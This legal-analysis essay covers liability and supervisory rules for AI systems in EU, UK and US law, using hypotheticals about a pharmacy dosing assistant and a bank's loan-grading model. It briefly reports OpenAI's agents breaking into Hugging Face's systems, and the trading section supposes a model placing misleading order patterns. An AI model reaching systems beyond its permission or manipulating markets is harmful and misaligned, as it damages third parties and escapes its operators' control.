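Under Article 4, anyone who develops a product for their own use is also a manufacturer, and the first commercial use counts as putting the product into service. If the pharmacy chain builds a dose checker that only its pharmacists see, and the checker's error injures a patient, the chain is the manufacturer. Januschewsky tells firms that using software internally does not make them manufacturers. That is right for his example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but Article 4 contradicts his similar reasoning about desktop tools he built for his own work.

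A firm can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product outside the original maker's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

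Fine-tuning an open-weight model to recommend doses, by training it further on a firm's own examples, could meet both conditions. The firm can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. This is harder to prove for a neural network than for a car, because fine-tuning often changes parameters that the model uses for everything, so there may be no unaffected part.

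### Which losses count

The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes and the defective product itself. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

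The Directive does not cover purely financial losses. The cost of treating the child counts because it follows from an injury, but a customer who overpaid for vitamins because of the chain's pricing software has no claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the losses themselves. A victim has to rely on contract, negligence or sector-specific rules to recover such losses.

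### A claim that nobody can explain

Under the 1985 directive, opacity worked mostly against the victim, who had to prove a defect in a system that nobody could explain. Under the new directive, it can work against the firm instead. Suppose the chain launches its assistant in Germany in January 2027, the child falls ill in March, and the developer has retired that version of the model by the time the family sues.

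1. The family shows that its claim is plausible, using the saved conversation and the hospital's records.
2. Under Article 9, the court orders the chain to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as instructions, logs, test results and complaints. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. The chain calls the answer a freak event. The model chooses words partly at random and had answered thousands of similar questions correctly. The family's expert studies the material and cannot tell why it gave an adult dose this time.
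4. The court turns to Article 10(4), which requires it to presume a defect if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving one, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely. The expert's failure supports the first condition. For the second, the complaints file contains eight earlier wrong doses, all in reply to long messages that began with an adult's medicines.
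5. The court presumes that the assistant was defective. It can presume the causal link on the same basis.
6. The chain now has to rebut the presumption.

To do so, the chain needs evidence of how the assistant behaved. Repeating that the model is a black box won't help, since this helped the family meet the first condition. Suppose the chain had tested the assistant on 3,000 messages of this kind before launch and found no wrong doses. The true error rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean 50 wrong doses a year if parents asked 50,000 such questions. A court might well decide that parents are entitled to expect fewer errors.

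The family's lawyer would probably also argue that giving an adult dose for a four-year-old is an "obvious malfunction", which under Article 10(2) leads to the same presumption without having to discuss complexity. The chain would reply that the malfunction wasn't obvious, because the answer was fluent and looked normal to the father. But the answer was dangerous largely because it looked normal.

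The chain might also blame the father for not reading the label on the bottle. Article 13 allows a reduction in liability for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom the injured person is responsible. A four-year-old is not responsible for his father, so the father's fault would probably not reduce the child's claim.

Disclosure reaches only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the chain does not hold the developer's internal test records, so the family should sue the developer too. Article 9 also lets a defendant demand evidence from the claimant, but not from its own supplier, so the chain needs a contractual right to the developer's test records. The court can require whoever discloses evidence to present it in an "easily understandable manner". This is the closest the Directive comes to a duty to explain, and it applies to evidence that already exists, after someone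 has been hurt.

### When a defect is undiscoverable

As a last resort, a firm in the supply chain can use the state-of-the-art defence in Article 11(1)(e). The firm must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the older version of this defence in *Commission v. United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in 1997. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission complained that this let firms excuse themselves by pointing to what was usual in their industry. The Court dismissed the complaint but held producers to the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation, whatever producers in the sector usually know or do. The Advocate General's example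 of inaccessible knowledge was research published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. A paper that anyone can download in English is plainly accessible, but a developer's unpublished test report is a harder case, particularly if the defendant is a deployer that never saw it.

A defect can be discoverable even if nobody can explain it. A test may show that an AI system recommends wrong doses without showing which parameters produce them. Opacity alone is therefore a poor basis for the defence that a defect could not have been discovered.

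The English High Court narrowed the defence further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when the blood service knew of the risk but could not detect the virus in a particular bag. The judge refused the defence because the risk was known. If courts treat language models the same way, a maker that knows its models sometimes invent doses could not use the defence on the ground that it cannot predict which message will trigger the next invented dose.

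The new text also extends the relevant period. The old defence concerned the moment when the product went into circulation, while Article 11(1)(e) refers to that moment "or" to the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. The better reading is that the defence fails if the fault became discoverable before the accident, even if nobody could have found it at launch. A firm might argue that it can choose the launch date, but if it could always choose the earliest date, it would never need the later period, and the words that added it would have no effect.

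### National versions

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws, and Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as having published bills. Januschewsky reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Until Austria passes its law, an injured person there cannot sue a private firm under the Directive itself and has to rely on existing Austrian law, which the courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

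States may keep existing rules that exclude the state-of-the-art defence, or exclude it for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies this. Finland's bill leaves the defence out. Freeman and colleagues found that Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden have chosen to keep it. But Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany's bill withheld the defence for genetically engineered products and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Luxembourg, which excluded the defence under the 1985 directive, had taken no significant public step by June.

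The Directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but differences are appearing. Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from the test in Article 10(4), so a claimant there may only need to show difficulties in proving the case. Denmark's bill lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented. A business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, which is reasonable because nobody yet knows how probable a defect must be to count as "likely".

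### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. Victims would generally still have had to establish the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

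In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about bringing back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and doesn't need more regulation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

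The new product liability rules already cover defective AI software that injures someone at home, so the charger is not the best example. The gap is clearer in a case Stanciuc mentions, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face is not a natural person and its systems are professional property, so it cannot claim compensation under the Directive. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer, but a fine does not compensate the victim. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that several members of parliament see this gap, including Axel Voss of the centre-right. Opponents can correctly reply that Hugging Face may still sue for negligence, but it would have to prove what went wrong inside another company's test, which is the kind of problem the withdrawn proposal was meant to ease.

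### Negligence in England

The EU's new product liability rules will apply in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the UK. In England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing this. For now, a family harmed by an AI assistant on a website would have to prove negligence.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement in July 2026 on how English law deals with unintended harm from AI. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out.

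The Taskforce expects anyone who uses AI to provide services for others to have a "sufficient understanding" of it, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The January draft, quoted in Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026), suggests this might mean that professionals should be able to explain how their AI works "at a minimum, in broad terms". This is close to an express duty to understand, though a modest one. A pharmacist could probably satisfy it by explaining that the model predicts text from patterns in its training data and that a wrong dose can be worded as confidently as a right one.

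The Taskforce is stricter about checking. In its view, a professional is likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate a new AI system and confirm that it suits the task, or fail to oversee its outputs. Failing to test the system can also be negligent. The chain could therefore explain its model well in broad terms and still lose because it never tested the assistant on questions about children.

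Firms closer to the point of use bear more responsibility. The developer of a narrow tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for a radiologist to spot and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. It would struggle, though, to call questions about medicines unforeseeable, since people often ask chatbots about them. A&O Shearman describe the firms between the model's developer and the customer as the "squeezed middle", because they may owe customers compensation that they cannot recover from the developer.

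Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce as finding liability "highly likely" for the developer or deployer when a system acts on its own, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This exception depends on whether the kind of act was foreseeable, not the specific events that led to it. The chain could have foreseen a wrong dose, even though it could not have foreseen the father's message.

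Some defendants can be liable even if they take reasonable care. Hospitals, for example, owe patients a duty they cannot delegate, so a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool after taking every reasonable step. It would then have to seek a contribution from the supplier. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the Taskforce added this analysis after its consultation.

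Opacity can also count against an English defendant, though less directly than under the Directive. The claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach, which may be impossible if nobody can reconstruct what the system did. If the evidence is missing because the defendant failed to record or keep it, the Taskforce expects courts to draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. It also suggests experiments that compare different inputs or safeguards. A chain that logs every conversation and archives its instructions provides evidence that the court can test.

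### American suits over chatbots

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Mindy Duffourc found that the same online gambling app was classified as a product in one state but not in another (*New Defects*, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). She also argues that the usual tests for defects work badly for AI because they suit products with fixed properties, whereas AI products exhibit behaviour. She proposes a new category of "risk management defects". Ramakrishnan instead defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to deal with harm from general-purpose models.

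The best-known early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the company's chatbots, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app's design rather than ideas or expressions in its conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones.

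*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) observes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision, while tort law depends heavily on foreseeability. California has blocked one version of that argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the chain could still argue in California that nobody could have foreseen the wrong dose.

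That argument is getting weaker as AI's failings become better known. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI can courts keep up* says claimants can cite widely recognised risks, such as invented facts and overreliance, as evidence of what a firm should have foreseen. They can also cite the firm's own AI policy as evidence of the care it should have taken, so if a firm promises to test every update and doesn't, claimants can use that promise against it.

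*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, raises a newer question about what a firm knew or could have found out. The parents of a 16-year-old who took his own life allege that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm. In its response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had violated its terms of use. If no employee read those messages, actual knowledge would be hard to prove. But a firm whose own software flagged a danger hundreds of times can hardly claim that it could not have found out.

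## What financial regulators expect a firm to know about its models

Courts usually don't examine what a firm knew until someone has been harmed. Bank supervisors send examiners while business is going well, and the examiners ask for evidence of who tested a model, what the testers found and what the bank did about it. Supervisors can therefore fault a bank for a model that has never lost it money.

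The early start makes sense because a bank can use a bad credit model to approve loans for years before the borrowers stop paying. By then the bank may be close to failing, and a lawsuit won't recover the money.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's bank uses a frontier model to assess small firms that want to borrow. The model reads each application and grades its risk from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank pays a developer for access through an interface. A loan officer makes the final decision but usually follows the grade.

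### What the 2011 guidance required

For fifteen years the main American text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. It describes model risk management, a bank's routine for testing, approving, monitoring and retiring the models it relies on.

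The guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be qualitative, so the bank's risk grades would probably have counted. An assistant that only drafts letters would not have counted, although a footnote also called for banks to control more qualitative tools rigorously.

Banks also had to write down what they understood. Someone who has never seen the model should be able to learn from that record how the model operates, what its limits are and what it assumes, according to a covering letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

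Validation, the formal checking of a model, began with conceptual soundness, the quality of the model's theory, assumptions, variables and data. In an ordinary credit scorecard, a validator might find that a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 40 points, ask why the deduction is 40, and check whether the data came from borrowers like the bank's own. With a frontier model, this step mostly fails. Nobody chose the variables, the developer keeps the training data private, and no established theory explains why a network trained to predict text should be good at ranking small firms by credit risk. The validator can still review what the bank built around the model, such as the instructions, the definitions of the five grades and the rule for sending difficult cases to a person.

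Sensitivity analysis works much better through an interface. The validator changes an input slightly and watches the output. A surprisingly large change can indicate an unstable model, according to the guidance as republished by the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures bank deposits. The bank could submit 500 old applications twice, unchanged, and find that 15 get a different grade the second time because the model is partly random. If shuffling the attached documents then changes 60 grades, their order is affecting the results, though it is irrelevant to credit. The validator still doesn't know why, but the bank can now require one order or run each application several times.

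Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened later. If the bank expects 2% of its grade-3 borrowers to default within two years, then 1,000 of them should produce about 20 defaults. If defaults are independent, chance would usually produce between 11 and 29, so 35 would call for an investigation. The calculation uses only grades and defaults, so it works however opaque the model is.

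The developer of a frontier model may retire the version that gave the grades before the results come in two years later. The bank could test the current version on old loans instead, but back-testing requires data from a period that the developer did not use in building the model, and the bank can't check this. If the training text included news reports of which local restaurants went bankrupt, the test would measure the model's memory rather than its ability to predict. The best substitute is probably early evidence from new loans, such as payments missed in the first three months.

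Once a model was in use, the bank had to keep monitoring it and to control and log every change to the code. A bank that uses a developer's model through an interface can log its own changes but depends on the developer to announce the rest. It can still count overrides, the cases in which loan officers reject the model's grade. Frequent overrides, or overrides that keep improving the results, suggest that the model needs revision. The bank can also compare the grades with those of its old scorecard or of another developer's model. Agreement is only weak reassurance, since two frontier models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

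All this work needed people who were willing and able to question the models. The Federal Reserve and OCC called this "effective challenge" and thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A bank can still make sure that its validators gain nothing from approving a frontier model. Competence is harder to ensure, because the people who know most about the model work for its developer, and the guidance did not let banks rely on a developer as their only source. Validators also have less influence, because they can get the bank's instructions changed or stop the bank from using the model, but can't get the model itself repaired.

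A bank had to validate a model even if it bought the model from a vendor. RiskSpan, a risk analytics company, quotes the instruction to "require the vendor to provide developmental evidence" about a product's components, design and intended use. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank had to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on comparisons with other models, and it needed a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the product. A very large bank might get some of this evidence from an AI developer under a confidentiality agreement, but a small one will probably receive only the public documents.

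The guidance did not ban opaque models, though. If a bank could not carry out a necessary check before using a model, it had to record that fact, tell users and senior managers, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. It had to reject the model only if the deficiencies were too severe to fix. It is reasonable to demand that a bank using an opaque system know which questions about the system it can't answer and restrict its use accordingly.

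### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) introduce the same text. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

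The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge from the earlier guidance. It drops the instruction to review every model at least annually, and an urgent business need now counts as a reason to use a model before validation is complete. It sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model risk management.

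The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to work out suitable controls through their own risk management. It is a little odd that the guidance covers a bank's old scorecard, whose every weight a validator can read, but not the frontier model that replaces it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

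There is a decent case for the exclusion, because the old test of conceptual soundness would have forced banks to avoid frontier models or pretend to understand them. But the new text already states that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than a review of the theory. The agencies could have extended that sentence to generative AI instead of excluding it, although a bank that can use a model only through an interface could make only the comparisons.

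They promised instead to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to December 2. The OCC's spring risk report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), includes "lack of explainability" and still-evolving validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, banks so far mainly use generative and agentic AI to raise productivity and improve customer service, but the OCC thinks they may extend it to material financial decisions. The bank with the risk grades already uses it for such decisions.

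The rules on suppliers are changing faster. Guidance from 2023 covers the whole relationship with a supplier, from planning and due diligence to termination, as Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023) explains. In September 2026 the regulators proposed new guidance, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and in November the OCC extended the comment period. The FDIC also wants an independent body to help certify that suppliers meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). A certificate could save thousands of small banks from sending an AI developer the same questionnaire, but it couldn't show whether the model grades a particular bank's borrowers correctly.

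### The OCC's framework for examiners

By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework, Bulletin 2026-54, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The OCC defines it as everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, plus the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. According to a footnote, AI helped prepare the framework, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

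The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same reasoning, the bank's frontier model would need few controls if it summarised applications and many more if it rejected them without a loan officer.

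Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors that can affect a system's risk classification, along with reversibility, autonomy and the effect on customers. Opacity can therefore put a system in a higher risk tier, but doesn't disqualify it. The OCC also recognises that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law. The bank's legal obligations stay the same, including any duty to give rejected applicants reasons.

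The framework ties the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing to how much the use matters. Examiners may also consider how far a bank has adapted its model risk management to systems that give varying answers, come from third parties or change continuously. Monitoring can cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This matters for the bank because a model can grade 98% of applications sensibly and still be disastrous for one kind of borrower. The OCC places supplier risk under assurance, together with testing, documentation and internal audit. This is useful because assurance concerns evidence that controls keep working, and a supplier's contractual promise is not such evidence.

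None of this binds banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework. A prudent bank will still read it, because its examiner will have it. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has similarly published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

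It is less clear how much an examiner can do about a bad answer. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. A poor validation file appears to be a problem of process and documentation, so an examiner who finds one may now have to connect it to a likely loss before objecting. That is difficult when the bank hasn't done the tests that would reveal the loss. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

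### Two rules for trading

Securities regulators have tried both requiring people to understand automated systems and limiting what the systems can do.

Under Article 2 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm's compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading systems and algorithms operate. They must also stay in continuous contact with people in the firm who have detailed technical knowledge. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on a market or give customers access to one. These brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker doesn't have to know where a bad order came from. If the limit is $5 million, the controls should stop a $50 million order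 whether a frontier model produced it or a trader typed an extra zero.

The American rule therefore works almost unchanged for an opaque system. The European rule fits less well because it assumes that somebody in the firm has detailed technical knowledge. If the firm rents a frontier model, its engineers know the software around the model, but the people who know the model best work for the developer. Article 4 leaves the firm fully responsible for software it buys and requires it to have sufficient knowledge and documentation. On a strict reading, a firm could not let such a model trade at all. A looser reading seems more plausible, since compliance officers never had to be able to read code. Under it, they would need to know what information the model receives, what goal the firm has given it, which orders it can send, how it has failed before and who can shut it off.

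Knowing what a strategy is for is useful because many problems can occur within order limits. For example, a model could place and cancel hundreds of small orders in a pattern that misleads other traders, with each order well within the limits. Someone who knows the strategy's purpose has a better chance of noticing. But that knowledge does little to stop a faulty software release like the one at Knight Capital, the broker in the first case the Commission brought under its rule. The EU regulation therefore also requires order limits and a kill switch, and the American rule requires a yearly review that the broker's chief executive certifies.

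### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors have kept AI within model risk management. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Its definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, so a system that writes credit assessments in prose can count as a model. When banks use a supplier's model, they should satisfy themselves that the supplier has validated it to the standard they apply to their own models, and check its performance using their own results. They should also make a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk management framework, which gives the regulator a specific person to question.

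Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on May 1, 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. It lets institutions match their controls to each model's risk, and a model's autonomy can count towards that risk.

A bank that uses the same frontier model to grade loans in London, Toronto and New York would therefore have to treat it as a model in London and Toronto, but could decide for itself whether to do so in New York. Neither the British nor the Canadian text solves the problem of showing that the system is conceptually sound. A British bank can't easily confirm that an AI developer has met the bank's own validation standard when the developer withholds the training data. But the bank has to decide what to do about that, whereas an American bank can wait until an examiner raises the question.

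### What belongs in a validator's file

For the bank's grading system, a good file would contain:

- the purpose of the system, the uses that the bank has ruled out and the name of the person responsible
- the exact model version, instructions and settings that the validator tested, with dates
- the developer's documents, and a list of the questions that the developer did not answer
- the tests, the raw outputs and the pass marks, which the bank should set before it sees any results
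- each known weakness and the restriction that deals with it (if the model grades seasonal businesses badly, a loan officer should assess them without seeing the grade)
- every check that the bank could not carry out, and the control that makes up for it
- the validator's objections and what managers did about them
- overrides, defaults and model changes since launch, and a plan for lending if the developer withdraws the model

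A file that shows little understanding of a model can be longer than a good one. Often most of it is the developer's benchmark scores, which don't show how the model grades dental practices in Ohio. The section on how the model works may be an explanation that the model itself generated and nobody checked. Dates may show that the pass marks were set after the results came in, or that the file describes a version the developer has already retired.

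Other signs appear only when an examiner compares the file with the bank's other records. For example, the monitoring report may show almost no overrides, while the loan officers' notes show that they change one grade in six. Or the validator may have reviewed a dozen systems and never had one changed, restricted or delayed. Under SR 11-7, examples of models changed after validation were evidence that validators had real influence, and an examiner can still ask for them. The examiner can also ask the validator which borrowers the model gets wrong. A validator who has tested the model properly will be able to name a few kinds of borrower and produce their loans.

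## Giving a person the reasons for a decision

Bank supervisors mostly want to know how a model behaves overall. Some laws also entitle an applicant to the reasons she was refused, and even an excellent validation file may not contain them. A validator can show that a model refuses too many young businesses without knowing why it refused a particular one.

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks the bank for $20,000 to buy a van. The model gives her the worst grade, the loan officer follows it, and the bank has to write to her.

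### What American lenders must tell her

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms. Lenders give these reasons in an adverse-action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons, so it can't just cite its internal policies or a low score. The duty covers business loans too, although a firm with revenue above $1 million generally has to ask for written reasons.

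The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The Bureau also thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The bank therefore doesn't have to describe the model's computation to the electrician, but it must know which facts about her produced the grade.

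A lender can't avoid giving the real reasons for a refusal by having the loan officer write the letter. If a scoring system refuses an applicant, the reasons must come from the scoring system. If the score is borderline and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. If an officer simply accepts the model's grade and then searches the file for a respectable reason, that reason played no part in the decision.

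The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to opaque models. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and its "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. A footnote adds that explanation methods applied after the decision only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. On a strict reading, this would stop most banks from using a frontier model to refuse credit.

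In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the reasons listed there were not the real ones. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty. The bureau had the better argument about the checklist, because ticking the closest reason on the form was already not enough under the commentary. Mogilnicki and Stein's objection is stronger where the circular asked for more detail about an applicant's behaviour, since the commentary accepts quite short descriptions.

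In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's library marks the CFPB's 2022 circular as withdrawn but not the 2023 one, which therefore appears to stand. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03". Its number and content are so similar to those of the 2022 circular that this may be a mistake, and a lender should not rely on it without finding the original.

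The circular's withdrawal removed an explicit statement that opacity is no excuse. Lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons under both the Act and Regulation B, which the circular interpreted. A lender could now try the excuse in court, but nothing in the regulation supports it. The bureau has narrowed other parts of Regulation B, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over those changes in October.

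### Colorado's new notices

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require similar notices for automated decisions about credit, jobs, housing, insurance and other services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives a deployer 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output but does not need access to the model's parameters. A federal credit notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it meets Colorado's requirements.

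The statute doesn't expressly require the notice to give reasons. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added that requirement. It also covered inferences, so an employer that rejected someone because of their presumed socioeconomic status would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. Fisher Phillips warned employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that a tool would become unusable if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons for an individual output. The state has since adopted its rules, which cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

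Developers must give deployers the information they reasonably need for these notices, or say that they are withholding it. This duty applies only if the system was marketed, configured or contracted for such decisions, or meets another qualifying condition. If a bank adapts a general-purpose model on its own, the model's developer may owe the bank nothing.

### What European law requires

In Europe, the electrician could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

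The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, because she needed it to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not work out from either which of their own circumstances had mattered. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

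Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot refuse access to trade secrets as a general rule. Colorado's statute is less strict with companies, since it lets a deployer withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer that it is doing so.

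The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. It may still apply when a loan officer signs off on the decision, because the Court held in 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

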